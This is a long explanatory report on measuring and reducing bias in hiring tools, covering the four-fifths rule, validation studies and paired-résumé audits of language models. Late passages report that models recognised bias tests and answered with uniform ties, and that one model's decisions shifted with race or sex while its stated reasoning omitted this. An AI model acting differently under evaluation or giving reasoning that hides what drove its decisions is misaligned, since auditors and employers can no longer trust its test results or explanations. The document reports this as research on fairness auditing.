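Regulators meanwhile adopted a simpler measure, the 80% rule. According to the blog post *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule* (Thomas, 2009), a panel of 32 professionals assembled by California's Fair Employment Practice Commission framed the rule in 1971, and the state published it in October 1972. Federal agencies had conflicting policies on employment tests at the time. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to resolve these conflicts.

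Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that a procedure with no adverse impact, the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, did not need a validity study. These studies were complex and expensive, so employers had a strong reason to keep the ratio above 0.8.

The agencies set out the calculation in EEOC's 1979 *Questions & Answers*. An employer works out each group's selection rate, then divides the lower rates by the highest. In their example, the hiring rates are 60% for white applicants, 51% for black applicants, 48% for Hispanic applicants and 45% for American Indians. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Because a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes, the rule of thumb indicates adverse impact only for American Indians.

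The agencies used the rule to draw an initial inference and to concentrate on serious discrepancies, and they denied that it tolerates 20% discrimination. Under the Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), a smaller gap can be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not be if it is based on small numbers.

Courts have relied on the rule even less. Raghavan and Kim conclude from the case law that plaintiffs can prove disparate impact with a ratio above 0.8 and can fail to prove it with a lower one. The Supreme Court noted in 1988 that the rule had been only a rule of thumb for the courts. Raghavan and Kim note that the EEOC again called the ratio a rule of thumb, and no substitute for a test of statistical significance, in *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on AI selection tools. Developers are therefore mistaken if they treat 0.8 as the legal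 definition of discrimination.

The Guidelines may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a plan to rescind the EEOC's interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The plan would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines or repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII.

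### Chance and statistical significance

If an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule. Fisher's exact test can show whether chance could explain the gap. The test is equivalent to writing "selected" on 17 cards and "rejected" on 23, shuffling them, and dealing 20 to each group. The groups would differ by at least three selections in about 52% of deals. This percentage is the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference.

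Now suppose that a much larger employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.96, comfortably above 0.8. For large samples, a common test divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, s is the overall rate, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. By convention, a gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In this case z is 2.83, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 times. In the worked example z is 5.4, so chance is an implausible explanation for the gap between A and B.

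Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.67 at both, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have shown adverse impact against men under the four-fifths rule. They rightly call the larger firm's gap clearly more meaningful, though it still isn't statistically significant at the 5% level (z = 1.63).

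The four-fifths rule often produces false alarms when groups are small. If everyone in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of selection, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time. Simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also showed that the rule often indicated adverse impact where the groups did not differ. Adding a significance test removed many of those false alarms. An earlier mathematical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, found that the rule could lead to large errors, both false alarms and missed cases of real disparity.

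Significance tests have the opposite weakness. When few people apply, they usually miss even a large real difference, which is why the agencies gave the simple ratio priority in 1979. When very many people apply, almost any difference becomes significant. A significant result means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, which may still be too small to matter.

Whether a gap matters can depend on which outcome an auditor compares. In one of the agencies' examples, an arrest-record check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact. A federal appeals court considered similar numbers in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), where about 99% of black police officers and over 99% of white officers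 passed a hair test for drugs. The court held that because the difference was statistically significant, the officers could establish a prima facie case of disparate impact without showing that the gap was large in practice.

### Who counts, and at which stage

An employer can pass the four-fifths rule for sex and for race and still fail it for black women. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the employer selects 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 black men and 35 black women. The selection rate is 42.5% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio between black and white applicants is also 0.85. The ratio between black women and any of the other three groups is 0.70.

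The agencies' 1979 answers did not require this comparison. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by sex or by race was unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup, but the example shows that this is not a safe assumption. They added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination. Checking combinations is harder because each subgroup is smaller and there are more of them. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the tool treats everyone alike.

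Hiring in several stages can compound a disparity or hide one. If a process has three stages with an impact ratio of 0.9 at each, every stage passes, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. But if the employer in the worked example interviews the 500 A and 380 B candidates its tool accepted and hires 100 from each group, the final ratio is 1.0, although the tool's was 0.76.

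Under the Guidelines, the agencies usually do not examine the parts of a selection process if its overall result, the "bottom line", shows no adverse impact. An employer may still be liable for one of those parts. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had used a written exam that black candidates for promotion failed more often, then promoted a higher share of its black candidates than of its white ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this final result was no defence against a claim by people the exam had excluded. An employer using AI to screen applications therefore has reason to check the screening stage separately.

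The ratio also depends on who counts as an applicant. Suppose a recruitment drive brings 250 more people from group B into the worked example, and the tool accepts 50 of them. The employer now selects 430 people from B instead of 380, but B's selection rate drops to 34% and the impact ratio falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If instead a badly worded advert deters 200 B applicants whom the tool would have rejected, the ratio rises to 0.95 even though the same people are selected.

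The Guidelines allow for both problems. Agencies may discount a gap if special recruiting has made the pool atypical, and may find adverse impact despite a small gap if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. Once people withdraw, the agencies stop counting them as applicants. Promotions may involve no applications, so the agencies treat the way an employer identifies candidates as a selection procedure in its own right. If software draws up a list of "high-potential" staff, an audit that starts from the list will miss everyone the software left off.

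### The case for each metric

Enforcement agencies favoured selection rates because an investigator can calculate them from applications and decisions without knowing how anyone performed. Selection rates also suit people who distrust performance records because the ratings in them can be biased.

The strongest official attack on this approach is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion, which does not discuss the four-fifths rule by name, argues that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability for unequal results will start choosing people by race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. On this view, unequal results matter only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination.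 According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for decades enforced the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact together without finding a conflict. The worry about incentives is reasonable, since in the table of repairs, adding 20 random people from group B is enough to pass the four-fifths rule. But an employer could also improve a poor ratio by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, which would not give any individual a preference.

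Hardt, Price and Srebro argued for equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A perfectly accurate tool satisfies it, but does not produce equal selection rates when base rates differ. They also argued that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. In hiring, it fits a common idea of merit, that people who can do the job should have the same chance of getting it. But it is hard to calculate in practice, because the employer must know how many good candidates it rejected.

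Equal error rates extend the same protection to candidates recorded as poor performers. This matters most when a false positive harms the person being assessed, as when a defendant is wrongly predicted to reoffend. In hiring, a poor performer who is wrongly accepted usually benefits, so the case for equalising that error is weaker, unless another applicant loses the job as a result.

Industrial psychologists, who design and validate employment tests, have mostly kept Cleary's definition of test bias. Under their professional standards, a test is biased when it predicts performance differently for different groups, and unequal pass rates alone are not proof of bias. This suits employers, since a calibrated score lets them compare any two candidates on one scale. They also need outcome data only for the people they hired, although patterns in that data may not hold for the people they turned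 down. This approach depends more than any other on trustworthy performance ratings.

Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual condition comes closest to addressing a rejected applicant's question, "Would I have got the job if I were a man?" It also identifies tools that treat two groups equally on average but mistreat individuals in both. An employer can test a simple version by altering a résumé, but the full version relies on causal assumptions that employers usually can't verify.

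Raghavan, who helped prove the impossibility theorem, and Kim argue against relying on any one of these metrics. They accept selection-rate tests in court, where a large disparity requires the employer to justify its practice but does not by itself prove discrimination. They are more critical of developers who use the same test as a target when building a model, because a developer can then adjust the model to fit the metric. A firm at that stage has information that a court will often lack later, and Raghavan and Kim want regulators to give firms reasons to run several kinds of test before anyone applies.

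## Validation studies: accuracy against equal selection rates

Personnel psychologists run validation studies to find out whether a selection tool predicts job performance. Equal selection rates do not show this, because an employer could achieve them by drawing lots, and the people it hired might perform poorly.

In a *predictive* study, applicants take a test, the employer hires some of them, and a researcher later correlates the hired applicants' scores with their job performance, usually measured by supervisor ratings. In a *concurrent* study, current employees take the test and the researcher compares their scores with performance ratings from about the same time. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that concurrent studies make up about 80% of the evidence on common selection methods.

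The raw correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings is usually too low, partly because the ratings are unreliable. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this random error weakens the correlation. To correct for it, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.16 becomes 0.16 ÷ √0.60, or 0.21. The correction doesn't remove a bias that supervisors share, so some of a test's measured validity can come from predicting that bias.

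The other reason is that only the people hired have ratings. If the employer hired those with the highest scores, the scores in the study cover a narrow range, and the relationship looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. The simplest correction is:

corrected r = U × r ÷ √[1 + (U² − 1) × r²]

Here r is the observed correlation, and U is the standard deviation (the spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of the scores of employees in the study. A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 if U is 1.5, but only 0.32 if U is 1.06.

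Researchers then average the results of many studies in a *meta-analysis*. Most studies don't report how widely applicants' scores varied, so researchers usually took an average U from the few that did and applied it to every study in the meta-analysis.

### Why the accepted figures fell

For two decades, the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In a 2022 re-analysis, Sackett and his co-authors argued that the usual correction for range restriction had inflated many of its figures. The correction relied on estimates of how much selection had narrowed the spread of test scores. These estimates came from predictive studies, in which employers had often used the test to choose staff, but they were also applied to concurrent studies. In a concurrent study, the employer has usually hired people by some other method, so their test scores vary almost as much as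 applicants' scores do. Sackett's team left out the correction wherever it saw no sound basis for one, and added newer data.

| Method | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 | Low end, 2022 | White–Black score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
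| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |

The low end is the validity that about nine in ten settings should exceed. The last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, between white and black people's average scores. Some of these differences come from samples of people who were not applicants.

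The change affects how much an employer can expect to gain from using a test. If an employer hires the top tenth of scorers on a test with a validity of 0.51, their performance should average 0.90 standard deviations above that of all applicants. With a validity of 0.31, the gain is 0.54. Validity also varies between settings. For structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, it averages 0.42 but ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so an employer can't assume that its own interviews achieve the average.

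Critics replied that concurrent studies also suffer from range restriction, since their observed validities are similar to those of predictive studies. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, answered that this comparison mixes predictive studies in which the employer used the test to hire with those in which it did not. An older meta-analysis that separated them found observed validities for cognitive tests of 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test, and 0.26 where it had.

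The critics also defended Hunter's estimate for cognitive tests, which relied on the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test. Hunter had no applicant scores, so he used the pooled scores of employees from many jobs instead. These were about 50% more spread out than the scores in a typical single study. Sackett and colleagues repeated the method on a newer set of about 38,000 people, but reduced the pooled spread by 10% because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce. The pooled spread was then only 6% larger than in a typical single study. With the same reduction, another team's re-analysis of Hunter's older studies implies about 16%. In the formula above, an observed correlation of 0.30 would rise to 0.43 with Hunter's figure, 0.34 with the 16% figure and 0.32 with the 6% figure. The critics are probably right that making no correction understates validity,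 but by the two lower figures the understatement is small.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and estimated a still lower validity of 0.22 for cognitive tests. Critics had suspected that an earlier version of this analysis relied too much on studies meant to promote newer kinds of test. Sackett, who worked on the analysis, and his colleagues reported that those studies gave no lower validities than the rest. The dispute continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) affirms the evidence for using these tests in hiring and admissions.

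Neither side argues that cognitive tests are useless, and Sackett and colleagues still consider them the best available predictor for jobs with long, expensive training. Their revised figures cover only established methods, so an average for interviews that people conduct and score doesn't validate software that scores recorded answers.

### How a score gap becomes a selection gap

Suppose scores in two groups follow normal curves with the same spread, but group B's average is half a standard deviation lower than group A's. The curves overlap heavily. If the employer sets its cut-off at group A's average, it selects 50% of A and 31% of B, an impact ratio of 0.62. If it raises the cut-off so that only the top 10% of A pass, it selects 3.7% of B, and the ratio falls to 0.37. The same test gives a lower ratio at the higher cut-off because the proportional difference between the curves grows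 towards their upper ends.

For a cut-off c standard deviations above A's average and a gap of d, the ratio is:

impact ratio = [1 − Φ(c + d)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c)]

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. The next table applies the formula to this gap and to the white–black gaps for structured interviews and cognitive tests.

| Share of group A selected | Gap of 0.23 (structured interview) | Gap of 0.50 | Gap of 0.79 (cognitive test) |
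|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

If an employer selects half of group A, it can pass the four-fifths rule only if the gap between the groups' average scores is no more than about 0.25 standard deviations. If it selects a tenth, the limit is about 0.12. An employer can therefore start failing the rule when more people apply for the same number of jobs, even if the tool and the score gap stay the same.

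### Reweighting the predictors

Psychologists call the conflict between accuracy and equal selection rates the *diversity–validity dilemma*. It looked worse when cognitive tests appeared to be among the most valid methods, because they also have the largest score gap between black and white applicants. Sackett and colleagues calculated how much validity an employer loses by dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six common methods. The combined validity fell from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old validity estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones.

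An employer can also keep a test but give it less weight. In 2007, Wilfried De Corte and his co-authors introduced a way to find the best compromises. They looked for combinations on the *Pareto frontier*, where no other set of weights would improve validity or narrow the gap without making the other worse.

A simple example combines a structured interview with a cognitive test. It uses the revised figures above and assumes the two scores correlate at 0.2. The impact ratios are for an employer that selects half of the higher-scoring group.

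| Weight on cognitive test | Validity | Score gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Validity peaks at a weight of about 40%. An employer that weights the two equally could have both higher validity and a smaller gap by relying more on the interview. Between 0% and 40%, it has to decide how much validity to give up for a smaller gap.

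These gains can be large. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, cite research in which Pareto weighting as much as doubled the share of minority hires at the same expected performance. They also present an online tool that can balance three goals, such as validity, diversity and cost. Weighting has limits, however. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) confirmed that dropping cognitive tests generally reduces adverse impact substantially with little or no loss of validity, but found that employers still had to give up some validity to reach an impact ratio of 0.80.

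Structured interviews are also hard to conduct with thousands of applicants, and the software employers use instead may work with thousands of data fields rather than six scores.

### Training a model to produce smaller gaps

Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, tested two methods on recorded video interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one US organisation. All five researchers worked for HireVue, which sells interview software. Performance ratings existed for the 13,518 people hired. The team transcribed the answers and turned each into 16,285 predictors, most of which recorded whether the applicant used a particular word. They trained models on 70% of the applicants and tested them on the rest.

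The researchers explain that if managers rate men lower, a phrase such as "my husband" may become a useful predictor because it is a proxy for the speaker's gender. In their first method, they calculate how much each predictor adds to group gaps relative to its effect on the predictions, remove the 100 worst predictors, retrain the model and repeat the process.

The second method keeps every predictor but changes what the model tries to minimise:

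total cost = prediction error + α × (sum of squared weights) + β × (sum of squared group gaps)

A group gap is the difference between one group's average score and the overall average. The α term penalises extreme weights, a standard precaution against fitting the model to chance patterns. Raising β increases the penalty on group gaps, which shifts weight away from the predictors that cause them. The researchers penalised gaps by ethnicity, sex and age together.

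| Model | Validity | Black–white score gap | Implied impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 predictors removed | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 predictors removed | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

The last column gives the ratios implied by the normal-curve formula and the published gaps, for an employer that selects half of white applicants. The penalty works better than removing a predictor because it can reduce the predictor's weight by any amount. With β at 1, the model loses little validity and just passes the four-fifths rule. But if the employer selected only the top 10% of white applicants, the implied ratio would be 0.64.

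The large sample and separate test data make this good evidence that the penalty can shrink gaps with only a modest loss of validity. It is weaker evidence about how well the model identifies good teachers, because performance was measured by a single proprietary rating of perceived quality and nobody could check predictions for rejected applicants. The researchers also used software to guess applicants' ethnicity, sex and age from names and video stills, with a reported accuracy of 87% for ethnicity.

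Another approach changes the training data. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested this on 2,501 applicants for jobs in a service industry, using the employer's past screening decisions as the label. They added copies of successful black and Hispanic applicants, or synthetic versions of them, until each group had the same success rate as white applicants. In the most accurate type of model, agreement with past decisions fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. The black–white impact ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.75 and the Hispanic–white ratio from 0.61 to 0.65, so both still failed the four-fifths rule. Without performance data, the experiment can't show whether the adjusted models chose better or worse workers.

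### Errors that a fairness constraint can add

Zhang and colleagues also proved a result about models that may use race in training but not when they score applicants. Suppose such a model must reach a certain impact ratio while selecting the people with the highest expected performance. Its ideal score is then:

score = expected performance + λ × probability that the applicant belongs to the minority group

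The model estimates that probability from the applicant's other data, so in effect applicants receive a bonus for resembling the minority group. A stricter required ratio increases λ.

Suppose λ is 20 and two black applicants compete for one job. The first has an expected performance of 75, but her answers resemble those of white applicants, so the model gives her only a 10% probability of being black. Her score is 77. The second has an expected performance of 68 and a 70% probability of being black, so her score is 82. Because of the constraint, the second applicant gets the job even though the first has the higher expected performance.

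In the researchers' simulations, more than 20% of the minority candidates whom an ordinary model would have selected lost their places once the required impact ratio reached 0.7. In one set of simulations, validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. The constrained models also tended to overpredict minority candidates' ratings, which is bias under Cleary's definition. Statistical tests detected differences in prediction between groups in 90% of 4,320 runs. The researchers found the same problem in real test data from a Fortune 500 company.

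Rottman and colleagues saw this overprediction in their own models and argued that it may be desirable if the ratings are biased. If the ratings are accurate, the employer gives up some performance for diversity. But even biased ratings would not justify how the bonus is shared out, since a black applicant whose answers resemble white applicants' may have faced the same prejudice and would receive a smaller bonus.

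### Adjusting scores by race or sex

The most direct method is to alter scores after the model produces them. An employer could rank applicants only against others of the same race or sex, then take the top 10% of each group. This would equalize selection rates without changing the ranking within each group.

US law forbids this. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using an applicant's group as a predictor in the final model, or building a separate model for each group, is probably illegal too. That would appear to rule out the remedy Kleinberg and colleagues described, in which a model uses applicants' sex to disregard biased ratings of women. Employers may still use *banding*, which treats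 everyone within a range of scores as equal regardless of group, although psychologists disagree about the practice.

It is less clear whether fairness-constrained training is disparate treatment. Rottman and colleagues maintain that neither of their methods is, because the model uses group data only in training and applies the same weights to every applicant. Zhang and colleagues compare such training to test designers' long-standing practice of checking results by group and then dropping or reweighting questions. The Supreme Court left room for this kind of design in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It ruled that New Haven was wrong to discard the results of a firefighters' test, but said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of all races.

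If the best constrained score under the formula with λ includes a bonus for probably belonging to a group, opponents can argue that the developer has adjusted scores by race through a proxy. Whether that argument succeeds may depend on how the developer narrows the gap. Dropping a question that has nothing to do with the job is easy to defend as better test design, but a penalty that lowers the weight of valid predictors solely to change the racial result is harder to defend.

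## Experiments that give language models matched résumés

An employer usually can't retrain a general language model to reduce gaps between groups, but it can test the model by sending it applications. In a *paired-résumé experiment*, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to identity, usually the name, and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the cue must have caused the difference.

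### The human baseline

Economists developed the method to test human employers. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago, résumés with white-sounding names had a callback rate of about 9.7%, compared with about 6.5% for those with black-sounding names. The gap was 3.2 percentage points, a 50% advantage for white-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger version with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the biggest US companies.

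Later papers quote two different gaps from the larger experiment. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall gap of 2.1 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a within-employer gap of 1.6 points, which compares applicants for the same kind of job at the same company.

### Fourteen models and one changed name

Gao and his co-authors gave a similar test to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US postings for entry-level jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. Both profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one profile at a time and asked it to decide, yes or no, whether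 to offer the candidate a phone interview.

In most pairs, both candidates got the same answer. The test relies on the *discordant pairs*, in which one candidate got a yes and the other a no. If names made no difference, the white-named candidate should win about half of these. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had 1,396 discordant pairs, of which white-named candidates won 953 and black-named candidates 443. The surplus of 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, gives a gap of 2.12 points. McNemar's test measures how unlikely such a lopsided split would be by chance:

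χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of discordant pairs won by each group. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the result for GPT-3.5 is 186.

| Model and release date | Candidates given a yes | Pairs won by white name | Pairs won by black name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for white names |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for black names |
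| DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for black names |
| GPT-oss-120b, August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant |
| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for black names |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven clearly favoured black names, and four had no significant gap. The other two favoured black names slightly, but those results are not significant after correcting for the 14 models tested.

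The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with results, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal through *post-training*, in which they teach a raw model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the sample includes only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues also see signs of a move towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that pattern, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the sample, has one of the largest gaps.

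Gaps in percentage points are also hard to compare with the human results. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91% of candidates, so its 2.12-point gap corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.98. The ratio for the employers in Boston and Chicago was 0.67. Even Llama 3.1 8B, with the largest gap in the table, has a ratio of 0.93. But few employers could interview nine in ten applicants, and the experiment doesn't show how large GPT-3.5's gap would be if it had to accept fewer candidates.

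A model's decisions can also vary with the candidate's name without favoring either group on average. GPT-oss-120b had no significant gap between groups, but its decisions differed within 2,803 pairs, or 12% of the total. Some of these differences may be random, since models can give different answers to the same request even at settings meant to prevent it.

Most results from before 2025 come from systems that have since been replaced. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match résumés to jobs by comparing texts, and found that they favoured female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases. Also in 2024, Bloomberg reported racial disparities in how GPT ranked résumés. The evidence was mixed even then, as *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes a 2024 benchmark, JobFair, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one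 of three industries.

### Higher salary estimates for men

In November 2026, Keita and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, favouring men. They took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The fairness-trained role did not consistently narrow the gap.

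Part of the conflict with Gao's results may be due to differences in the questions put to the models. A model could recommend women for interview slightly more often and still suggest lower pay for them.

The cues were different too. Gao's team changed only the name, while Keita's versions also differed in title, pronouns and descriptive words. Men might be "decisive" and women "empathetic", and some of the phrases for men, such as "senior manager", could pass for qualifications. To separate these effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and combined each sex's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptive words. The results for the recruiter role were:

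| Model | Effect of male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded words | Combined effect on salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%, not significant | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In the senior role, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect only for Llama, but male-coded words raised the estimate in all four models.

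The age of the models is another possible reason. None of Keita's models was from the newest generation, and one, GPT-3.5, has since been retired. It favoured men in both experiments. But age can't explain the results for GPT-4o-mini, which both teams tested. It favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao's interview decisions and men in Keita's salary estimates. The salary effect was no longer significant when the descriptive words stayed the same, so most of the disagreement between the results for this model seems to come from the wording.

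DeepSeek, by contrast, favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, but a male name, title and pronouns raised its salary estimate even when the descriptive words did not change. The type of decision probably matters, although the two teams may have used different versions of DeepSeek. Employers should therefore test a model's salary suggestions separately from its shortlists.

### Tests that affect their own results

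*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, applicants with Black-sounding names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, and the rates of yes decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points.

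The models also ranked candidates in groups of four. When the four résumés differed only in names that signalled race, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the researchers asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. An obvious test may therefore fail to reveal a preference that would affect an ordinary shortlist.

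To disguise the test, the researchers mixed strong and weak résumés and rotated the names among them, so that every group appeared equally often at each level of quality. The models stopped producing ties, but there was still no significant gap between groups. Being listed first, however, improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as that of race or sex.

To check whether the test that found no gap could have detected one, the researchers added artificial disparities to some of the triage rankings. The test estimated an added effect of 0.50 at 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish effects of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The results therefore rule out large gaps under these conditions better than small ones.

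Those conditions included short prompts with little information about the employer, and adding such information can affect the results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found gaps close to zero. They then added details from real companies' careers pages, such as the name, location and a description of the culture. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended black candidates for interview 6 to 9 points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. Across all their tests, differences reached 12 points, always in favour of black or female candidates.

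Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference to the gap. Asking the models to reason before answering removed it, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In a test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's race or sex, but neither appeared as a factor in the written reasoning.

These models are older than Vohra and Ravikiran's. Newer models may be less sensitive to company details, but the short prompts can't show whether they are. Until someone tests current models with realistic instructions, an employer shouldn't assume that a clean result from a simple test applies to its own system.

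### Editing the model

Karvonen and Marks tried four different anti-bias instructions, and none worked reliably once they had added realistic details. They then changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which carry information about the text, including an applicant's likely race and sex. The method has three steps:

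1. Run the model on texts about white and black people, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. After rescaling, the result is a direction, u, along which the activations differ by race.
2. Measure where each group's average lies along that direction and take the midpoint, b.
3. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else unchanged.

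For activations v, the edited version is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far the activations lie along the direction. If white candidates averaged 4 and black candidates 2, the edit would set every applicant's value to the midpoint, 3. The researchers did the same for sex and applied the edit to every word fragment at every layer of the model.

They tested the edit on four models whose internal workings are public. With realistic prompts, it reduced gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. The edit also worked where deleting names would not have helped, on résumés that had no racially distinctive name but mentioned an alumni network from a historically black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown.

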